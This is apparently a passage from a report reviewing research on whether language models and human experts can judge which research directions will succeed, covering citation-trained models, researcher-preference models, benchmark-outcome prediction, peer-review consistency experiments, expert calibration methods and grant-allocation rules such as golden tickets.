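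Gong and colleagues argue that the models can't be relying only on surface cues, because untrained models did no better than chance. This doesn't follow, since training could be what teaches a model which cues go with which journals. They also ran a more direct test, in which they shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea. A small model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had probably relied heavily on how the pitches were written. The larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

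They also trained a model on articles from 2015 to 2020. It scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles, and put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, apparently because journals have become more selective. A model of a field's judgement can therefore become outdated as the field's standards change.

Gong and colleagues describe what the models learned as collective tacit knowledge, meaning standards that a field applies although no member can fully state them. They point out that training a model to reason in words before answering gave worse results than training it on the tiers directly. This fits Polanyi and Kuhn's view that people pick up such standards from examples. But the result comes from one training set-up in one field, and Tong and colleagues' models write out their reasoning and do well. Reasoning may help with only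 some of these tasks, or one team may have trained its reasoning model better.

### Copying one researcher's preferences

Citations and journals reflect the judgement of many people. A funder who trusts Ruth wants to reproduce her judgement in particular, but she can't supply 700,000 choices.

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer the judgement of seven researchers in quantum algorithms from only 15 choices each. The method is similar to policy capturing. A language model scores every proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. A weighted sum of the differences between two proposals' scores then predicts which one a researcher will choose. The system can also add rules that apply only in certain cases. For one researcher, a rule might be that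 novelty counts for less if the proposal uses a toy dataset.

The system starts with weights and rules meant to represent researchers in general. A second model then finds mistakes in the first model's judgements by checking them against what happened after a piece of research was proposed, including later papers and citations. It revises the written scoring guide and the general rules, but may not add facts that nobody could have known at the time. The system then adjusts to each researcher's 15 choices.

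The system scored 0.693 on ten further choices per researcher, weighted by the researcher's confidence, but the general model scored 0.680 before it had learned anything about the individual. The difference of 0.013 amounts to about one of the 70 test choices. When Fan and colleagues used a weaker language model, each researcher's own choices seemed to matter more. The score rose from 0.538 to 0.613, although it was higher after 13 choices than after 15.

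Putting a researcher's 15 choices in a language model's prompt scored 0.479. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which requires the right answer whichever proposal comes first. A language model comparing two proposals directly can change its choice when their order changes, which can't happen with a formula that scores each proposal separately.

The researchers clearly differed. Two of them made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, and the personal rules helped predict what each would choose. A separate trial with 20 researchers compared the personalised system's suggestions with those of a language model that had the same history in its prompt. When their rankings differed and one suggestion got more attention, it was the system's 68% of the time. Attention meant opening, refining or adopting a proposal, so it doesn't measure whether the proposal was good.

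In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected far more judgements from fewer people. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-written ideas, five for each of 400 research requests, on a five-point scale for how much they liked them. Gu and colleagues trained a separate model on the ratings of each researcher and each of three language models, then tested the trained models on requests kept out of training. The table shows how often each model put two ideas in the order the researcher preferred.

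| Model trained on the ratings of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Second researcher | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The model trained on a researcher's own ratings predicted that researcher's judgements best, but the model trained on the other researcher's ratings did almost as well, so most of what these models learned was common to both people. Models trained on language models' ratings did much worse for both researchers, though they also received a literature review, so the comparison is not exact. If Ruth and Daniel resemble these two researchers, the funder could mostly reproduce Ruth's judgement from Daniel's ratings, and would need Ruth's own ratings mainly for the cases where they differ.

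Gu and colleagues then trained a small model to write ideas that each researcher's copy would rate highly. The two researchers compared these with ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, without knowing which were which. One preferred the tailored ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. Someone choosing at random would pick the tailored ideas at least 19 times in 30 about 10% of the time, so these results are encouraging but weak.

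Neither study checked whether the ideas that researchers liked would work, which matters because even a perfect copy of Ruth's judgement would repeat her mistakes.

### Choosing the next step for a real project

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) think that citations and journal decisions reflect visibility and prestige more than quality. They tested eight existing models, rather than training one, on a choice similar to those researchers make, with a reference answer that is available without waiting years.

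The questions are based on 19 machine learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026. Each question gives a project's goal, the hypotheses tested and the main results, then asks which of two directions the project should pursue next. One direction comes from the authors' remarks about future work. The other comes from a similar paper, and a language model checked that it was a plausible next step. There were 80 pairs, and each model was given every pair in both orders.

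The models chose the authors' direction in both orders for between 45.0% and 67.5% of pairs, where random choices would give 25%. A crude rule of always choosing the direction closer in wording and meaning to the project description would have scored 80%, higher than any of the models.

Ten people also answered some of the questions, and chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have given them 50%. We can roughly compare a model with them by adding half of its inconsistent answers to its consistent choices of the authors' direction. By this measure, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the authors' direction in about 76% of single questions. But the people saw only 23 of the 80 pairs, and those 23 may have been harder or easier than the rest.

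Models preferred the other direction in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, regardless of which direction was shown first. These preferences mostly survived changes to the wording of the question, and several models often shared them. In these cases, the models tended to favour testing whether a method would scale up or generalise. For example, the authors wanted to build one method of adapting language models into existing software. GPT-5.2 Pro treated that as engineering and preferred testing whether the method would work more widely.

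Trehan and Chopra don't count this as a mistake, since the other direction may have been better. They measure agreement with authors and make no claim about accuracy. Remarks about future work are also an odd record of what authors prefer, because authors sometimes list things they don't intend to do. What the same people did next would be closer to a real choice.

### Comparing models with a whole field

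Choosing between two options is easier than coming up with one. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had them write proposals. It then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers researchers in those areas published in 2026.

Zhong and colleagues compared the literature and ideas in the proposals with those in the papers. For literature, they measured how far each proposal's references overlapped with those of the most similar paper, and how far each paper's references overlapped with those of the most similar proposal. For ideas, they used a language model to check whether proposals shared a paper's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and gave rarer matches more weight. Because researchers' ideas also differ, they scored the 2026 papers against one another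 and called the result the human level.

The AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level on literature and 18% on ideas. With more proposals, the scores levelled off well below the human level, even when there were as many proposals as papers.

The agents matched researchers' problems and motivations far more often than their approaches and plans. For example, the 2026 method ReMoE addresses the time large models lose loading specialised parts of themselves from memory. It retrains the model to reuse parts it has already loaded. An AI proposal on the same problem would leave the model unchanged and try to predict which parts it will need next. Researchers rarely match each other's approaches either. Only 4% of the 2026 papers in machine learning systems matched another paper's approach.

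A researcher publishing in August 2026 could read papers from that spring, but the agents' literature stopped the previous December, so some of the gap may be due to the agents lacking recent papers. Four of the six models were released in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the papers, but this doesn't seem to have helped, because the two older models matched more human ideas.

The 18% does not measure how good the ideas were. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half proposals and half papers, without being told which were which. Llama 4 Scout, the model that matched the most human ideas, got the lowest ratings, averaging 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer but averaged 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers.

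Zhong and colleagues conclude that the proposals that matched no paper were mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. Reviewers gave these proposals 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for proposals that did match a paper, but the overall ratings differed by only about one point (37.9 against 39.2). Reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so they may have marked some down for that reason. The conclusion may be right, but it depends on reviewers' guesses about success, which are the kind of judgement in question.

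Before asking whether a proposal is promising, a reviewer needs to check whether its experiments can answer its question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on this. It reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, leaving out the results, and labelled each one sound or unsound using the conference reviewers' soundness scores.

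The models passed 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they passed 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones. The stricter instruction made the models harsher but no better at telling the two groups apart. Their average accuracy across the two groups was 59% with the first instruction and 58% with the second, where guessing would give 50%.

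The conference reviewers had seen full papers, so some of their low scores may reflect problems in the results that no one could have spotted in a proposal. Twelve machine learning researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals from the same text the models were given. The models still passed 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. In the TASTE benchmark for safety research, where the task is instead to choose the more promising of two proposals, the best model was only slightly better than chance.

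### What a successful copy would mean

Models trained on old choices do better than guessing on new papers, pitches and ideas. They would not if every good choice of research direction had its own peculiar reasons. So the choices follow some general pattern, including parts that nobody has written down.

That pattern may be popularity. Suppose that in 90% of pairs the more fashionable direction is also the better one. A model that always picks the fashionable one will be right 90% of the time, but wrong in the other 10%, where the funder most needs help. Researchers can check for this by testing the model only on those cases, for example on work that the field ignored for ten years and then came to depend on. Average accuracy across hundreds of thousands of ordinary pairs can't show whether the model has learned more than popularity.

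Popularity would become a bigger problem if funders relied on the model. Funding attracts researchers to a topic, and they write more papers that cite one another. If the model were then retrained on those citations, they would seem to confirm its earlier advice, even if that advice was poor.

A copy can also fail when someone optimises for its approval. Gu and colleagues trained one version of their idea-writing model without the separate checks on novelty, feasibility and faithfulness to the literature, so its reward came mainly from a copy of GPT-5.6 Terra. When Terra itself compared the two versions' ideas, it chose the full version's in 69 of 76 pairs. Ruth's copy might similarly be reliable on proposals written before it existed but much less reliable once applicants can practise on it.

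Most of these copies are no easier to put into words than Ruth's own judgement. The main exception is Fan and colleagues' system, because the funder can read and dispute its weights and rules. Tong and colleagues' models write out reasons, but these may be plausible yet unconnected to what actually caused the models' choices, like the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings.

Even an unreadable copy has a practical advantage over Ruth, because it can score a thousand proposals while she would tire and give up after fifty. The funder could add a famous lab's name to each proposal and see how much the copy's scores rise. If the copy adds half a point for the name, the funder can ask Ruth why. She may say that the lab's experiments are usually reliable, which the funder can check, or she may be embarrassed and want the half point taken off.

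## How well expert judgements predict which research succeeds

A faithful copy of Ruth's judgement can only be as good as the original, and so far the funder has had to trust that her judgement is good. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman started from opposite views of expert intuition and worked out when it is reasonable to trust it. Klein admired it, having studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, distrusted it. As a young man he had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He went on feeling just as sure after figures from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

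### When to trust an intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that people develop reliable intuitions under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that signs people can notice are linked to what happens later, and people need plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because infections produce early symptoms and a nurse soon finds out whether she was right. Some nurses could spot babies developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers took them through particular cases and found a range of signs. Some weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

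Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts for many years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this more to the subject than to the experts, because large historical changes are too complex for anyone to forecast.

AI research includes tasks with quick feedback and tasks with slow feedback. Ruth can find out within hours whether she has guessed correctly why a monitor raises false alarms, but she waits years to see how a research direction turns out. Her intuitions about experiments could become very good, though she has had little chance to develop any about directions.

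Ruth may not notice which of her judgements are skilled and which aren't. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are normally skilled at only some parts of their job, and that a good intuition feels no different from a bad one. Financial analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term questions, which makes them confident about long-term ones too. Ruth's success with false alarms could similarly make her too sure about where the field will be in 2031. Both psychologists like an exercise called a premortem, in which a team about to start a project imagines that the project has failed and writes down why. This may bring out doubts that Ruth would otherwise keep to herself, but she still won't know how often such doubts are right.

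Feedback can also mislead. A doctor in the early twentieth century often predicted which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Because his predictions kept coming true, he had good reason to trust them.

### Predicting which of two methods will win

Benchmarks give AI researchers some of their clearest feedback, so we might expect them to predict benchmark results well. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this using pairs of methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, that published papers had compared on at least three benchmarks. A language model described each method without giving its results, and the task was to say which method had won on more of the benchmarks.

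In one study, 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs of research ideas, spending about nine minutes on each pair. The majority of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what we would expect from chance.

The researchers still agreed with each other more than they would have by chance. On average, each sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS. But five people tossing coins would each be in the majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The researchers therefore shared some opinions about what makes a method work, and these opinions didn't help them. For example, they may have favoured difficult mathematics, since they were often misled when the more mathematical method was the worse one.

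Taking only the best researcher on each topic raised the human score to 60.0%. This isn't evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues chose the best researchers using their scores on the same pairs. If five people guess on nine pairs each, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average. (The real researchers tended to give the same answers, which would lower this figure somewhat.)

The system that Wen and colleagues built did better. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search papers published before June 2024. Every test pair included at least one idea published after that. The system was right on 29 of the researchers' 45 pairs (64.4%). The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 78%, and its lead of seven pairs could be luck. It also scored 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, and that result can't be luck.

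The comparison with people is also slightly unfair to the system. It had to answer correctly with each pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would have scored 25%. The researchers gave only one answer per pair, so guessing would have scored 50%. Under the system's rule, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before training. Wen and colleagues call this no better than chance, but chance would be 50% under that rule only for a model whose answers never depended on the order.

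We would expect something like this result from Kahneman and Klein's account. They cite a review of 136 studies that compared simple formulas with human judges, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the humans were in 8, and the rest were roughly ties. Formulas are more consistent than people, as Goldberg showed with formulas that imitated psychologists' judgements. They can also detect weak signs that a person would probably miss, if they have thousands of cases to learn from.

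The researchers also had less information than usual. In her own lab, Ruth would know which method her colleagues had already struggled to get working, and she could run a small test. The result mainly shows that a panel can't predict much from a written description in nine minutes. Unfortunately, many proposals are reviewed in a similar way.

### Whether the models learned something general

A model might do well by picking the newer method or the one with the longer description. To check for this, Wen and colleagues divided their pairs by many such features. Accuracy differed little between pairs where the newer method had won and pairs where it had lost. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts and kept 289 that they could test. The system averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% on pairs where it didn't. So the system may have used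 some shortcuts, but they can't explain most of its success.

The model scored 63.6% (21 out of 33) on unpublished ideas. Each question paired a new idea with an existing method, and researchers had tested the new ideas to see which did better. The sample is tiny, and always picking the new idea or always picking the existing method, whichever won more often, would get at least half of the questions right.

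*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) repeated the exercise with a much smaller model, using 11,488 pairs from public NLP leaderboards. Training raised the model's score from between 20% and 25%, roughly the level of guessing under the same strict rule, to 77.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. The trained model got 85% of pairs right when the two methods were far apart, but 71% when they were closest. The closest pairs are probably more like the choices a funder finds hard.

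This test is less like forecasting than the earlier one. Mule and colleagues made sure that no method appeared in both the training set and the test set, but the two sets covered the same years. The model could therefore learn from a 2023 result and then "predict" one from 2021. It also favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs, although the researchers argue that newer methods often are better.

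The gains were smaller in other fields. On leaderboards for tasks such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same model scored 46%, well above guessing but far below 77%. The best of their models scored 67.5% on test pairs from Wen and colleagues. The patterns that predict success also seem to change over time, so someone who learned them in 2021 may need to learn them again. An older OpenAI model, whose knowledge stopped in 2021, reached only 53.7% after Wen's team trained it on the same 6,000 pairs. The team suspects that GPT-4.1 did so much better partly because it knew more about recent research.

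GPT-4.1 scored 77.0% when Wen and colleagues trained it on the answers alone, but only 48.0% when they trained it to write its reasoning first. Mule and colleagues got better results, with scores of up to 73%, by rewarding reasoning that ended in the right answer. But the model that did best on Wen's pairs often gave shallow reasons, sometimes preferring a method for being "more recent" when the descriptions had no dates.

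### Ideas before and after somebody carries them out

Experts usually judge an idea before there are any results, and nobody carries out most of the ideas they dislike, so their judgements are hard to check. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) got round both problems by testing NLP ideas that experts had already rated. Some came from human researchers and others from a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

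| Average score out of 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas: effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas: effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas: excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| AI ideas: excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Human ideas: overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas: overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers who judged the ideas before execution clearly preferred the AI ideas. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, though with only 43 projects this lead could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell by too much to be due to chance, and significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The first reviewers had apparently given credit for qualities that made an idea seem promising but didn't help when someone carried it out.

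This matters to a funder even if newer models propose better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, because the same mistake can benefit applicants who write persuasively or have a model polish their proposals.

Within each group, the scores before and after were mostly only weakly related. AI ideas that had seemed more exciting even tended to become less exciting papers. That could easily be chance, because with 24 ideas, two unrelated scores would show a correlation stronger than 0.2 in either direction about a third of the time.

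The later scores aren't a perfect measure of success either. They are reviewers' opinions of a four-page paper, and a good idea could score badly because the person assigned to it was unlucky or slow. Si and colleagues checked how faithfully each project followed the original idea and how good its code was. Human and AI ideas scored about the same on both, so poor execution probably doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. It could still have made the ranking within each group less accurate.

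### Two committees, the same papers

If reviews are very noisy, any relationship between them and later success will look weak. The organisers of NeurIPS measured this noise in 2014 by sending about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran that experiment, re-examined the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, but the disagreement was greater among the papers they accepted. Each committee accepted about 43 papers, and they had only 22 in common, so a second committee would have replaced about half of the programme. Two committees choosing at random would have shared just under a quarter of their accepted papers.

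(People had forecast the disagreement rather well. Before the results came out, the two organisers guessed 25% and 20%, and the median forecast on a public website was around 30%. They were forecasting a number that would be known within weeks.)

The average scores from the two committees had a correlation of 0.55. After adjusting for some reviewers being more generous than others, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into a part shared with other reviewers and a part specific to that reviewer, and found that the two parts were about equal. If the reviews in Si's study were similarly noisy, the highest correlation to expect between scores before and after execution was about 0.55, even if the first reviewers had foreseen everything they could.

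The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 and found little improvement. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers and that, as before, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review were rerun. The analysis also suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the choice more arbitrary, which is a problem for a funder who can support only two proposals out of a hundred.

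Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often people had cited the papers since 2014, which is only a proxy for the papers' value. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Scores did predict citations for rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

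The first half of that seems right, but the second is harder to establish from these numbers. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation shrinks when the sample includes only papers near the top. If scores had a correlation of 0.3 with citations across all submissions, and the conference accepted the top 23% by score, the correlation among accepted papers would be about 0.15, which is at the edge of the range consistent with the data. So reviewers may have had a modest ability to predict citations that would be hard to detect in this sample. The result is still discouraging for a funder, who also has to choose among proposals near the top.

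Cortes and Lawrence see some value in disagreement among fallible reviewers, because if they all made the same mistakes, they would reject the same kind of paper every time.

### Choosing the next step

Decisions within a working session come closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Anthropic tested its models on such decisions using records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

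Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, were preferred 51% of the time. Suggestions from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, were preferred 64% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 72% based on 129 moments.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's step had turned out badly, and says the comparison isn't like for like, so Mythos Preview didn't necessarily have better judgement than the researchers. The judge would also prefer an equally good colleague's suggestions more than half the time, because she wouldn't repeat every mistake. In Anthropic's second test, on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

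The two results together give a rough idea of how the model would do in ordinary work. If every moment were of one kind or the other, the model would win half of all comparisons only if about 68% of moments were mistakes by the researcher (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%). Few researchers are wrong that often. But most real moments probably fall between the two extremes, and neither test covers those.

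The judge had information that the researcher's step had led nowhere, but nobody had tried the model's step, which might have led nowhere too. The judge was also a Claude model and may have favoured suggestions like those it would make. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, because all the models were tested on the same moments and scored by the same kind of judge. However, part of a newer model's gain could have come from sounding more like the judge.

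The funder can't tell from this evidence whether a model could choose between research on monitoring and research on latent knowledge. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark is closer to that choice, but it measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether the research succeeds. Models trained on citations have learned to predict how much attention research gets, which is also different from success.

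### What an accuracy of 64% is worth

A judge who is right 64% of the time sounds barely useful, but she can improve a selection quite a lot if she has many ideas to choose from. To see how much, suppose that each idea has a true quality and that Ruth gives it a score. Both follow a normal distribution (the usual bell curve), and r is the correlation between them. If we pick two ideas at random, the chance P that Ruth puts them in the right order is

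P = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

which we can turn round to get

r = sin(π × (P − ½))

with the angle in radians. For P = 0.644, this gives r = sin(0.452) = 0.44.

Suppose Ruth scores ten ideas and the funder funds the one she scores highest. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The idea's true quality is on average r times as far above the mean as its score, so with r = 0.44 it is 0.44 × 1.54, or about 0.67, standard deviations above the mean. About three quarters of all ideas fall below that level.

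| Accuracy on pairs | Correlation with true quality | Average gain from picking the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 64.4% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.54 |

Improving the accuracy of judgements can help more than adding ideas. At 64.4% accuracy, choosing from a hundred ideas instead of ten raises the gain from 0.67 to about 1.10. Raising accuracy to 77% while still choosing from ten ideas raises the gain slightly more.

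Judging research ideas takes much less time than carrying them out. Ten ideas form 45 possible pairs, and five experts spending nine minutes each on every pair would need about 34 hours in total, a third of the time it took to carry out one idea in the study by Si and colleagues. This would be an excellent use of a funder's money if the experts were right 60% of the time, but the researchers scored only 49%, which is no better than choosing at random.

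The calculation makes several assumptions that may not hold:

- The 64.4% comes from 45 pairs, and its margin of error allows a gain of anything from almost nothing to about 1.2.
- The formula needs accuracy on random pairs of ideas. Wen's pairs each came from a single paper, and they left out ties.
- "Quality" in their study means winning on benchmarks. The correlation with what the funder wants, such as fewer disasters, could be much lower.
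- All ten ideas cost the same, and Ruth's mistakes don't depend on how good an idea is. She might be good at spotting bad ideas and unable to tell good ones apart, as the NeurIPS reviewers perhaps were.

A few projects may produce most of the benefit of research. If each standard deviation of quality makes a project three times as valuable, a judge with a correlation of 0.44 would pick a project worth about 1.9 times the average, and a perfect judge would pick one worth about 3.7 times the average. A mediocre judge would still be useful, but would miss much more of the value than a better one.

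### Weighting experts by their record

If two experts disagree and one of them is usually right, the funder should listen to that one. Roger Cooke's classical model is a method for identifying that expert. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, foodborne disease and the volcano on Montserrat.

Along with the questions they care about, the organisers ask each expert some calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert typically gives a middle value and a range she is 90% sure contains the true answer. If she understands her own uncertainty, then out of 20 true answers, about 1 will fall below her range, 9 in the range but below her middle value, 9 in the range but above her middle value, and 1 above the range.

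Suppose Ruth's answers come out as 6, 5, 4 and 5, meaning that more than half of the true values fell outside ranges she was 90% sure of. The model calculates the probability of a result that bad if her stated confidence were accurate, which is about 0.00001. Daniel's answers come out as 2, 8, 9 and 1, which gives a probability of 0.83.

An expert could do well on this test by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their accuracy falls below a cut-off. Daniel gets nearly all the weight even if Ruth's ranges are twice as informative as his. In the long run, experts do best under this rule by saying what they really think.

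Experts' probabilities are often inaccurate. In 33 studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting the claim that their probabilities were accurate. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert who scored at least 0.05. In 26 of the 33 studies, weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than either averaging them equally or averaging their ranges. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. When they use different questions for each, the advantage is smaller but doesn't disappear. Most of this evidence comes from people who use the method professionally.

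The funder can't easily replace the calibration questions with something simpler. In a few studies that asked experts to rate each other, the ratings were negatively correlated with performance. Weighting experts by their citations worked about as well as weighting them equally. Experts' scores on general knowledge questions didn't predict how well they did in their own field.

### Why research directions offer so few test questions

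To use Cooke's model on research directions, the funder would need directions whose worth is already known. Ruth has probably read about any direction that has clearly succeeded or failed, so the funder would be testing her memory. New directions avoid this problem, but their results take years to arrive.

It also takes many questions to recognise modest skill. The funder would need about 200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing. Ruth could make 200 guesses about experiments in a year, but she may not see 20 research directions succeed or fail in her career.

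Nobody tests most of the directions that experts reject, so Ruth could be wrong about every one she turns down without any of those errors appearing in her record. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random, so that unpromising ones got the same effort as promising ones. A funder could do the same with projects that take a hundred hours, but hardly with programmes that cost $10 million.

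Funding also helps to make the forecast come true. Suppose Ruth recommends either monitoring or latent knowledge, and the one she recommends gets $10 million. Each has a 40% chance of producing a usable tool with the money and a 5% chance without it. Whichever she recommends will be eight times as likely to succeed as the other, so her record will look impressive even though the two were equally promising.

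The funder can reduce this problem by asking how likely a usable monitor is with the grant and how likely it is without it. Only one of these forecasts can be scored, but Ruth will no longer get credit for the grant's effect. The forecasts should be about something anyone can check, such as whether a monitor will catch 90% of scripted sabotage with fewer than one false alarm a day.

Smaller questions with quick answers are easier to find. Google DeepMind's comparison of autoencoders with linear probes would have been a good one if several experts had forecast the result before the team ran it. A funder could collect questions like this from every project it supports and build a forecasting record for each adviser within a couple of years, though this would only measure how well advisers predict experiments, not how well they choose research directions.

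Experts can't forget what happened after 2015, but researchers could train a model only on text written before then and ask it which directions of that year were worth pursuing. They could immediately check its predictions against hundreds of known outcomes, though almost all of these would come from directions that somebody had decided to fund.

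## From many judgements to a choice of what to fund

The funder has to award grants this year, but nobody will know for years which of its advisers forecast well. It needs a rule for turning their conflicting ratings into amounts of money. Suppose four advisers rate two directions from 1 to 5.

| | Ratings | Average | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 3.00 | 5 |
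| Monitoring | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.25 | 4 |

If the funder averages the ratings, monitoring wins. Under a champion rule, which lets one adviser's strong support settle the matter, latent knowledge wins.

The choice of rule matters most when supporters can't fully justify their view. The two advisers who love latent knowledge don't have to persuade anyone under a champion rule, but if the funder averages all the advisers' judgements, they have to change a critic's mind, which they can't do with reasons they can't state.

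Averaging can still favour divisive directions if the scale is different. Averaging scores from 1 to 5 treats the step from 4 to 5 as no bigger than the step from 1 to 2. Gekker and colleagues used a stretched scale that turns a 4 into 10 and a 5 into 100. On that scale, latent knowledge averages 45 and monitoring 3.25. A funder who thinks that a few projects produce most of the benefit can therefore reach the champion's choice by averaging scores that reflect that belief.

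Under a champion rule, one reviewer's mistake can get a poor proposal funded, and this becomes more likely as the panel grows. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly giving a poor proposal a 5. The chance that at least one does so is 34% with four independent reviewers and 65% with ten. A funder who uses such a rule has to give reviewers a reason to champion sparingly.

### Golden tickets and programme managers

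One option is to give each reviewer a "golden ticket", which Feliciani (2026) describes in *Wildcard in the review panel*. The ticket lets a reviewer choose one proposal per funding call to be funded whatever the other reviewers think. Because she has only one, she has a reason to save it for a proposal she really believes in.

Science|Business reported on plans to pilot golden tickets at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF's programme officers make the final decisions after a panel reviews the proposals, and they can already fund one that the panel ranked a little lower. A ticket would give panel members similar discretion. According to the Good Science Project, the theory behind such tickets is that applicants who need every reviewer's approval drift towards safe ideas. If so, tickets could improve the applications as well as the choice among them.

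There is very little evidence on whether tickets work. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used a version of them in a programme for unusual ideas, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of ticketed projects with those the same reviewers chose together.

Discretion for programme managers has a longer record. DARPA, the US defence research agency, hires managers for a few years at a time to design programmes and choose the teams. A manager has to convince the agency's leadership that a programme is worth running, but doesn't need a panel of outside scientists to agree about each proposal. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s, left behind a set of questions that managers still use. In shortened form, they are:

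- What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
- How do people do it today, and where does that fall short?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will work?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
- What are the risks, how much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What tests, midway and at the end, would show that it is working?

Ruth could answer all of these for monitoring in an afternoon. Daniel could answer most of them for latent knowledge, but he would get stuck on why his approach should work and might struggle to name a midway test. So the questions favour directions whose supporters can explain their reasoning. A manager who has spent months talking to Daniel may back him anyway. The tests make that less risky, because a manager who stops a failing project after a year loses only the first year's money.

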